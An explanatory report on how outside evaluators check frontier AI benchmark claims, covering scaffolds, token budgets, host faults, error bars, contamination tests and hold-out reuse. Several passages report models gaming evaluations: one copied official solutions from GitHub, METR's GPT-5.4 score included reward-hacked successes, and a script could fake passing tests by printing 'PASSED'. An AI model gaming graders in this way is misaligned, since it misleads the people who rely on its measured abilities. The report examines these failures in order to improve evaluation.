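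Even a million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to ten million tokens on 12 FrontierMath problems. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by 11.7 points on average, with an uncertainty of 11.0. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in each attempt, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was right, whereas Epoch AI marks a single submission. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting the score against the number of tokens, which would show whether a model was still improving when the evaluator stopped it.

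A reader also needs to know how many runs a score covers. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 in a single run. The ordinary GPT-5.4 reached 38% only when Epoch AI ran it ten times and counted every problem it solved at least once.

### Prompts matter little, scaffolds often a lot

In an essay on why scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each words the question differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Even the two from OpenAI differ in both wording and temperature.

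Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% from a single run has a standard error of about three points. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same program. Prompts used to matter more, even on simple tests like this one.

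Scaffolds had a much larger effect. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks. It doesn't say whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the score. If they are shares, an 11% rise from 60% would be only 6.6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as percentage points (a harness is another name for a scaffold). This is probably right, since people usually give differences between scores that way, but the paper offers no separate measurement.

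Scaffolds matter partly because developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than others. A model can fail a repair task because it can't use an unfamiliar scaffold's tool for opening the file. In a review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that some models often failed to call the tools they had, which ended the attempt.

The table shows six models, from older to newer, each with two scaffolds.

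| Model | Test | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, DeepSeek's claim) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL, a shared scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
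| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

The last two rows come from *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks. Both models did slightly worse in their own developer's coding product than in a simple scaffold that works with any model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by just 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, likewise found that for open-weight models the scaffold changed the cost more than the accuracy.

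Newer models therefore seem to do well with plain tools, at least in coding. Scaffolds can still make a large difference in tasks that involve more text than a model can handle at once, because the software then controls which text the model keeps. This is probably why GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's features for managing long conversations than with ARC Prize's standard software.

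Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once through the web app with web search and once with Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, but only four were the same.

### When the host is at fault

Epoch AI's essay also describes running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, with four runs each, keeping everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between hosts.

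Some hosts rejected requests because too many were arriving. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Epoch AI sent many of its requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to hosts. OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's use of the service in these experiments. The reasoning-effort setting didn't reach gpt-oss on Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

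These faults usually lower a score. If a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly and the host fails at random on one request in ten, the score falls to 72%. Epoch AI made such faults visible by allowing only three retries and then marking the answer wrong. It normally keeps retrying for its published scores, so faults should lower those scores less. But retrying helps only if the evaluator notices the fault, and an answer that breaks off early can look like an ordinary wrong answer.

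Hosting providers ran GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators therefore face the most faults just after a release, when people most want a score. They can use the developer's own API as a reference for checking a host's results, but it often has weaker data protection.

The format of the requests can also affect scores. On tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API format and the common one most companies support. An evaluator who uses the common format for every model saves a lot of work but could badly underestimate some of them.

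### One set-up for all models, or the best for each

Evaluators who want to compare models usually give them all the same scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has every model work through a plain command line, so a model can't score higher because its developer built a better scaffold. Epoch AI says that evaluators who want to find out how much the best models can do need to use leading products such as Claude Code.

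A shared set-up is not necessarily neutral. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop with a command line, a file editor in Anthropic's style and an editing tool in OpenAI's style. Epoch AI chose these tools partly because other developers often adopt them, but a model trained on different tools may still be at a disadvantage. A shared set-up also becomes outdated. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and models' scores rose significantly. It has since added Claude Code and Codex as alternatives. (By then the benchmark itself was losing favour. OpenAI stopped using it that month because of contamination, as it explains in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).)

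Using the best set-up for each model has its own problems. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a scaffold until the score stops rising may be fitting it to that particular test. Evaluators also have to decide how much work to put into each model's scaffold, and a model can come out ahead because its scaffold got an extra week. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest running every model with several scaffolds instead of a single shared one. This would show how much of a lead depends on the scaffold, but testing five models with four scaffolds would take 20 full runs.

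Developers usually have good reason to report scores from the best set-up they can find, and those scores can be honest. Whether users can get the same performance depends on what the developer sells. Anyone with a subscription could use Claude Code, so ordinary programmers could get Opus 4.5's 55.4%. But OpenAI used an internal scaffold to get its higher score for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, and its December 2024 score for o3 came from a model it never released. In such cases an outside evaluator can run the test correctly and still get a much lower score.

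### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends that evaluators choose the set-up to suit the claim they want to test.

| Claim | Recommended set-up |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
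| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| A model's safeguards hold up | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

OpenAI calls it a measurement failure to test a model's capabilities with a scaffold or budget that holds the model back. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound. OpenAI cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

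It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $10 and works one time in 20, a success costs about $200. This could be a trivial sum for a criminal, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

Evaluators should also review samples of the model's work for anything that distorts the score, such as refusals, contamination, faulty problems, deliberate underperformance or reward hacking, which means earning marks through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six hours.

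This is sound advice, and independent evaluators recommend much of it too. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of it. It wants outsiders who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex, its coding product, and it suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing different companies' coding agents. Codex is open source, so rivals can inspect it, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from it on *SWE-Serve*. Still, a company whose model finishes behind OpenAI's in Codex could object that the scaffold favored OpenAI.

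### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test exactly

OpenAI also asks evaluators to publish their settings and budgets. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people do so, using a database of about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. Of its 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lacked the temperature, the limit on answer length, or both. Across all models, at least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases.

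For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only the database, so a setting could count as missing if a developer published it elsewhere and nobody copied it over, but this seems unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as 96.5%.

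GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, show why the missing settings matter. Three organisations reported scores, ranging from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. The difference is 71 problems, far too many to be due to chance. Reuel and colleagues think different set-ups are the likely cause, but without the settings a reader can't tell which score to trust.

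Most scores could not be compared, because for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not adjust for the number of questions in a test.

An exact replication needs more than the temperature and answer length. Even with everything else in place, scores can vary a little because models answer partly at random and because the way a host divides a model among its processors has a small effect.

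### Grading errors and published logs

Automatic graders make mistakes even when the problems are correct, and some of these mistakes involve the format of the answer. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and for a version of Mistral 7B. Both models often failed to write the answer in the required form, for which Epoch AI gives no marks, so their scores reflect their ability to follow instructions more than their knowledge of science.

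Software tasks need more complicated graders, which can go wrong in more ways. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they classed the grading software or test environment as the main defect in 247 of its 731 tasks. They repaired 228 and dropped 19. In a fault common to multiple tasks, the grader started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, crashed, and reported that it had run no tests. Another fault made the grader lose track of failed tests, which could let a wrong solution pass.

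A model can also exploit the grader or the environment. When the test still allowed internet access, one frontier model copied the official solution from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The original grader ran on the same virtual machine the model had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". They now move the model's changes to a clean copy of the machine before grading.

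Evaluators make ordinary mistakes too. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort 32 times for its study of repeated attempts, but a bug in its software set the effort to medium. The correct score for a single run at high effort was 27%, two points above the score at medium. Epoch AI itself found and disclosed the mistake.

Outsiders are more likely to catch such errors if the evaluator publishes its logs. For most of the benchmarks it runs, Epoch AI lets anyone see every exchange with the model, the number of tokens and how each answer was scored. Readers can tell whether the model got the science wrong, didn't follow the required format or ran out of tokens. They have to solve a CAPTCHA first, meant to stop automated programs from collecting the questions for training data.

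Saving the answers also lets evaluators correct some errors without rerunning the models. After Epoch AI found the faulty FrontierMath grader in January 2026, it could regrade the old answers.

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes logs only for the public sample problems, because the other logs would reveal the private problems. Outsiders can check that the procedure works as Epoch AI describes it, but they can't look for grading errors in the problems that make up the score. An evaluator could publish the full logs once it retires a test, though by then most people will have moved on to newer models.

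## Deciding whether the outside score contradicts the claim

An outside evaluator who uses the same model, problems and settings as the developer will still rarely get exactly the same score. The two scores usually differ by a point or two by chance, and by much more on a small test. To decide whether an outside score contradicts a claim, a reader has to work out how large a gap chance could produce, and then what a larger gap would mean.

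### How much a score varies by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 10% of 290 problems, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 290), or about 1.8 percentage points. In about 95% of samples of this size, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the whole pool of problems, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.5% to 13.5%.

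This figure reflects luck both in which questions the benchmark contains and in how well the model happens to answer them. If each of the n questions gets K attempts and the score is the average, the squared standard error is (Q + A/K) / n, where Q measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model and A measures how much its answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly, so Q is 1/12 and A is 1/6. Asking every question twice then cuts the squared error by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't change which questions are in the test.

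Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the variation between attempts, because doing so can change the score itself. In one of his artificial examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The model averages 67% at normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always gives its more likely answer.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using arithmetic problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A model that can solve one version of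 a template can usually solve the others, so ten versions provide little more information than one. Software tasks from the same code repository resemble each other much less. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* to show that the formula makes error bars too narrow on small tests. The problem is most obvious for scores near 0% or 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and the formula gives that score a 95% interval of 93% to 102%. It would give a perfect score a standard error of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which can't go past 100% and for Astra runs from 87% to just under 100%.

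These methods are old, and free software can apply them, but most published evaluations still lack error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces one such program.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

To compare two scores, Miller divides the difference by its own standard error, which combines the standard errors of both:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the scores differ only by chance, z will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

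OpenAI claimed that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, probably on 180 problems, and Epoch AI measured about 10% on 290. The standard errors are 3.2 and 1.8 points, which combine to 3.7. Dividing the 15-point gap by 3.7 gives a z of about 4.1. A common variant assumes that both scores reflect the same ability and estimates the error from the combined results, 74 solved out of 470, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a z of about 4.3. If the ability were the same, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 70,000 tries. With these numbers of problems, a claimed score of about 16% would have been the highest that chance could plausibly explain.

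The calculation is approximate because the two sets of problems probably overlapped, while the formula assumes separate samples. If the same problems appear in both tests, an easy selection raises both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller's formula for that case subtracts a term for the correlation r between the two scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

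With a correlation of 0.3, z would rise from 4.1 to 4.7. The overlap therefore makes chance an even worse explanation.

Related problems would instead lower z. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the 300 problems, an average of about five or fewer each, and a model may be good at one author's specialty. By the standard formula that Qiu uses, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per author and ρ is the correlation between results on the same author's problems. If ρ is about 0.04, as for tasks from one code repository, the standard error grows by 7%. If ρ is about 0.74, as for versions of one arithmetic template, the standard error doubles and z falls to about 2.2, which is still above the threshold. A correlation that high is hard to believe for problems written by research mathematicians.

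So chance did not produce the gap. That rules out very little, because nobody seriously argued that OpenAI and Epoch AI had run the same model in the same way. A large z shows that something differed between the two tests, but not whether the difference was fraud or a bigger computing budget. For example, GPT-5 scored 29% in one of Epoch AI's tests and 46% in another that allowed 32 attempts per problem. Someone who saw only the scores and didn't know about the 32 attempts would calculate a z of 4.2, even though both scores came from the same model.

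### Eight claims about GPQA Diamond

Developers and outsiders use the same 198 public questions for GPQA Diamond, unlike in the o3 case. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared each developer's claimed score with its own result.

| Model | Claimed | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
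| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
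| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if nothing else differed. None of the p-values is close to 0.05, and the largest gap is 2.8 points. Epoch AI concluded that most claimed scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. It also looked for a specific trick, running the model many times and submitting the most common answer to each question, and found no sign of it.

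The gaps are reassuringly small, but the p-values are less informative than they look. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score, which includes random variation from the choice of test questions. That variation can't explain a gap, because both sides used the same 198 questions. The calculation also leaves out random variation in the developer's own run, which can explain a gap. These two mistakes partly offset each other, and which one matters more depends on how many times the developer ran the test.

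For example, a single run of Llama 4 Maverick has a variance per question of 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.221. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.8 points implies a variance of 0.028² × 198, or 0.155. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test. If it did so here, averaging removed 15/16 of the variance between attempts, which must therefore have been about 0.07 for a single run. The remaining 0.15, about two-thirds of the total, comes from the choice of questions and drops out of the comparison.

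The remaining standard error is about 1.9 points for one run and 0.5 for an average of 16. If Meta reported a single run, z for its 2.8-point gap is about 1.4, which is unremarkable. If Meta also averaged 16 runs, z is about 4.2, as high as for o3. Epoch AI doesn't specify in its comparison how many runs Meta used. The higher z would mean the gap needs some explanation other than chance, but it would not show that Meta had inflated its score, since a better prompt could easily add three points.

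Epoch AI's test could also miss a fairly large exaggeration. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed 6.3 points to count as significant, so Anthropic could have claimed 79% for Opus 4.1 and passed. If both sides averaged 16 runs and published the results for each question, a comparison like the one for Maverick would reliably detect a gap as small as two points.

The table provides weak evidence, from very few models, that developers' claims tend to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's scores. Six of the eight claims are higher. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven claims are on average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's scores, and a t-test of whether the true average difference is zero gives a p-value of about 0.02. With Mistral included, the average difference is 0.7 points and no longer statistically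 significant. A difference of about a point could also arise simply because developers took more trouble than Epoch AI to find settings that suit their own models.

Some claims fail Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI found a ten-point gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an uncertainty of 3 points, which gives a z of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001. The model isn't in the table because Epoch AI included only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was Opus 4.1. So the finding that claims match outside scores holds only for eight leading models on one test.

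### Comparing held-out and shared problems

Two testers can get the same score even if it is inflated because the model had already seen the problems. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's results on problems its developer has with its results on problems withheld from the developer. If training on the first set helped, the model should do better on that set.

Epoch AI appears not to have published this comparison for o3, but it did for three later OpenAI models. In the table, "held out" means that OpenAI did not have the solution and may not have had the problem either. The numbers solved in the last two rows were calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

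| Model and problems | Held out | Shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, best of two runs | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 22 of 53 (42%) | 123 of 237 (52%) | 0.2 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers because it counts possibilities instead of relying on a formula that works only for large samples. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. If it made no difference which problems Epoch AI had withheld, the 15 solved ones would be spread at random over the two groups, and the chance that exactly k of them were held out would be

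C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives 1.7% for k = 10. Adding every other split that is equally unlikely or more so, in either direction, gives 2.7%.

This small p-value is no reason to suspect OpenAI, because exposure should raise the score on the shared problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro did much worse on those. A one-sided version of the test, which checks only for an advantage on shared problems, gives a p-value above 0.99. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting", where overfitting means doing better on particular test problems than on others that are equally hard.

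Such a large difference in the unexpected direction suggests that the two groups of problems weren't equally hard. The held-out problems may have been easier, or fewer of them may have had wrong official answers. All three models did better on the held-out part of Tier 4, but this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, because the models were related and attempted the same problems.

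If the held-out problems were easier than the shared ones, that difference could have hidden the effect of exposure. Suppose a rival company's model, which had seen none of the problems, solved 55% of the held-out ones and 10% of the shared ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the shared problems would then look suspiciously high, even though it scored far higher, 55%, on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has tested other companies' models on the same 48 problems, so it could make this comparison, but its announcements of the GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro results don't include it.

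The exact p-values shouldn't carry much weight. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems and gave the model credit for both. If it had marked one of the ten held-out successes wrong, the p-value would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.03. The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI said that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. Fisher's test gives the same result, but the ordinary z-test gives a p-value of 0.03 for that model's Tier 4 results.

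According to Bowyer and colleagues, the z-test finds differences too readily in samples this small, and Fisher's test not readily enough. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. That calculation gives a probability of about 98% that GPT-5.4 Pro is really better at problems like the held-out ones.

### What 53 held-out problems can detect

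GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1 to 3 are the only ones in the table that go in the direction you would expect from exposure. The model scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error of that difference is 7.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 points lower to about 25 points higher, which is compatible with no exposure or a lot of it.

An evaluator can calculate in advance how large a difference a comparison is likely to find. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a real difference of that size would turn out significant in 80% of tests. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ problems and a model that solves a share p, the smallest such difference is about

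2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80%. With 53 held-out problems, 237 shared ones and a model that solves half, the result is 21 points. A real advantage of ten points would be significant only about a quarter of the time. On Tier 4, with 20 and 28 problems, the smallest difference that the test would reliably find is about 40 points.

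Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to half of the 290 problems, it could have reliably detected a difference of 16 points. It would need about 390 problems in each group to detect a difference of ten points, far more than FrontierMath has. A hold-out set of 53 can therefore show that a model has memorised a large share of the answers, but a developer's gain of five or ten points from exposure would probably go undetected.

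Comparing scores on the same problems is much more sensitive, as the GPQA example showed, but a test for exposure can't use that method because it compares shared problems with withheld ones. Carefully pairing similar shared and withheld problems would help, as would using scores from other developers' models to estimate how hard each problem is.

### Why a hold-out set wears out

Every use of a hold-out set reveals some information about it, even if the problems stay secret. When a developer uses the score to decide what to do next, later versions of its model start to fit that set.

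Error bars on a hold-out score are valid only if nobody used the hold-out set to build the thing being tested. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and kept half of them as a hold-out set. A program selected measurements that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the best 500. Because the labels were random, its true accuracy could not exceed 50%, but it scored over 63% on the hold-out set. The standard error for 10,000 examples is half a percentage point, so an ordinary test would have put the result 26 standard errors above chance.

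Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the hold-out set. It compares the scores on the training data and the hold-out set. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hold-out score with random noise added. It stops responding after a fixed number of these noisy answers. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

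*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their score each time. It describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. A team submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The final submission scores well on the questions behind the leaderboard but no better than guessing on any others. After k submissions on n questions, the false gain is proportional to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it.

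Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, so even thousands of submissions add little error.

A developer could inflate its FrontierMath score by choosing between versions of a model, though not by the majority-vote attack, because random answers score about zero. An evaluator with pre-release access, as Epoch AI had for GPT-5.4, may be measuring a model that its developer can still change. The developer might get scores for ten equally good versions on the 53 held-out problems and announce the highest. If the problems' difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, luck between attempts gives each score a standard error of 5.6 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 8.6 points too high on average. On all 290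 problems, the excess would be 3.7 points. Running the chosen version again would remove this excess, but it would not remove an advantage gained from months of making choices that suited those 53 problems, which would show up in every run.

Thresholdout would be hard to apply to such a small set. The guarantee Dwork and colleagues proved requires more than 500 held-out problems, even ignoring its constant factors, to answer ten questions to within ten points with a 5% risk of error. The Ladder is easier to use but would hide any score that wasn't an improvement. Outside evaluators also publish scores for weaker models, because customers want to know about them.

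In practice, reuse often does less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a competition where 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions, scored on 3,600 photographs. They suggest that people often behave like the Ladder unintentionally, paying attention to a new score only when it is well above the previous best. An evaluator that tests each model once, after release, and publishes only the total also reveals very little, since a score on 53 problems can take only 54 values. The advice to publish question-by-question results makes sense for a public test like GPQA Diamond, but doing so for a hold-out set would reveal far more than the total does and use up the set faster.

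## How long each stage takes

Producing an outside score takes six stages: making the test, getting access to the model, adapting the testing software, running the test, repairing failures, and reviewing and publishing the result. Some of this work can happen before a developer announces anything. Epoch AI's check of o3 came 119 days after the developer's claim, but the work Epoch AI did after getting the model took only the last two of those days.

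The table separates durations that someone recorded from those that someone planned, estimated or calculated.

| Stage | Measured | Planned, estimated or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Making the test | 32 days from Epoch AI's announcement of FrontierMath's errors to the corrected version; about a day of human work for a monthly edition of ArXivMath | 4 to 6 months to write a new set of hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's job advert |
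| Getting access | 117 days from OpenAI's claim for o3 to its release | – |
| Adapting the software | – | – |
| Running | 4 days for the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra; several days for four people to enter FrontierMath into the Gemini app | About 3 to 17 hours for FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 (calculated below); a few days for the institute's automated tests |
| Repairing failures | 2 days from METR's learning of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to a preliminary report | – |
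| Reviewing and publishing | 5 days from that preliminary report to publication | – |
| Everything after access | 2 days for o3 on FrontierMath; 15 days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at METR | 1 to 2 weeks for the institute's automated tests, several weeks for its most thorough ones |

Evaluators rarely say how long they spend adapting their software to a new model, perhaps because they do it during the first trial runs.

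METR's dated account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best record of a whole evaluation. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected almost all the results in its report after this warning, but still sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November. It published the report on 19 November, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. More than half of the time had passed before METR could be sure which results it could use.

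The AI Security Institute tries to do as much as possible before it has the model. It designs its tests, then writes, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait.

### How long a million tokens takes

FrontierMath allows a model 1,000,000 tokens per problem. At 100 tokens per second, a round number chosen for this example, an attempt that uses the whole allowance would take 10,000 seconds, or 2 hours and 47 minutes. If every attempt did so, running the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 one after another would take about 34 days.

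But no problem depends on the answer to another, so the evaluator can send many at once. If N is the number of problems, c the number running at the same time, L the tokens per attempt and v the speed, the total time is about

T = (N / c) × (L / v)

with N / c rounded up to a whole number of batches.

| Problems running at once | Time for all 290 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 days |
| 10 | 3.4 days |
| 50 | 17 hours |
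| 290 | 2.8 hours |

A model that writes 25 tokens per second would take four times as long, but a fully parallel run would still finish in about 11 hours. Most real attempts should be shorter, because many stop before the limit and because the limit also counts tokens the model reads, which it does much faster than writing. Running Python code adds a little time, up to 50 minutes for a hundred runs of at most 30 seconds each.

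The developer may not allow all 290 attempts to run at once, because together they would use 1.74 million tokens per minute. If the evaluator's account were limited to 500,000 tokens per minute, the run would take at least 9.7 hours, however many problems the evaluator sent at once. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives such limits as one reason an ordinary account can be inadequate for serious testing.

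Running tests of AI agents in parallel also saves time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes software that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading agent tests over hundreds of virtual machines.

For a test like FrontierMath, running the model on the problems is seldom the slowest stage. An evaluator can start in the evening and have most of the answers by the next day, whereas writing the problems takes months and getting access to the model can take just as long. Running time matters more once the test exists and the evaluator has access, especially if requests keep failing or single attempts are very long. Adding machines lets more problems run at once, but it can't shorten an attempt, because each step depends on the one before. With the ten-million-token budget that McFadyen and colleagues tried, a full attempt at 100 tokens per second would take 28 hours. FrontierMath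 Erdős allows 72 hours per problem, so even a fully parallel run could take three days.

### What a full evaluation costs

Running problems in parallel barely changes the price, since the evaluator pays for the same number of tokens either way. The total can still be high. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected costs for many benchmarks, including these:

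| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | A set of tasks for general-purpose assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all | About $40,000 |

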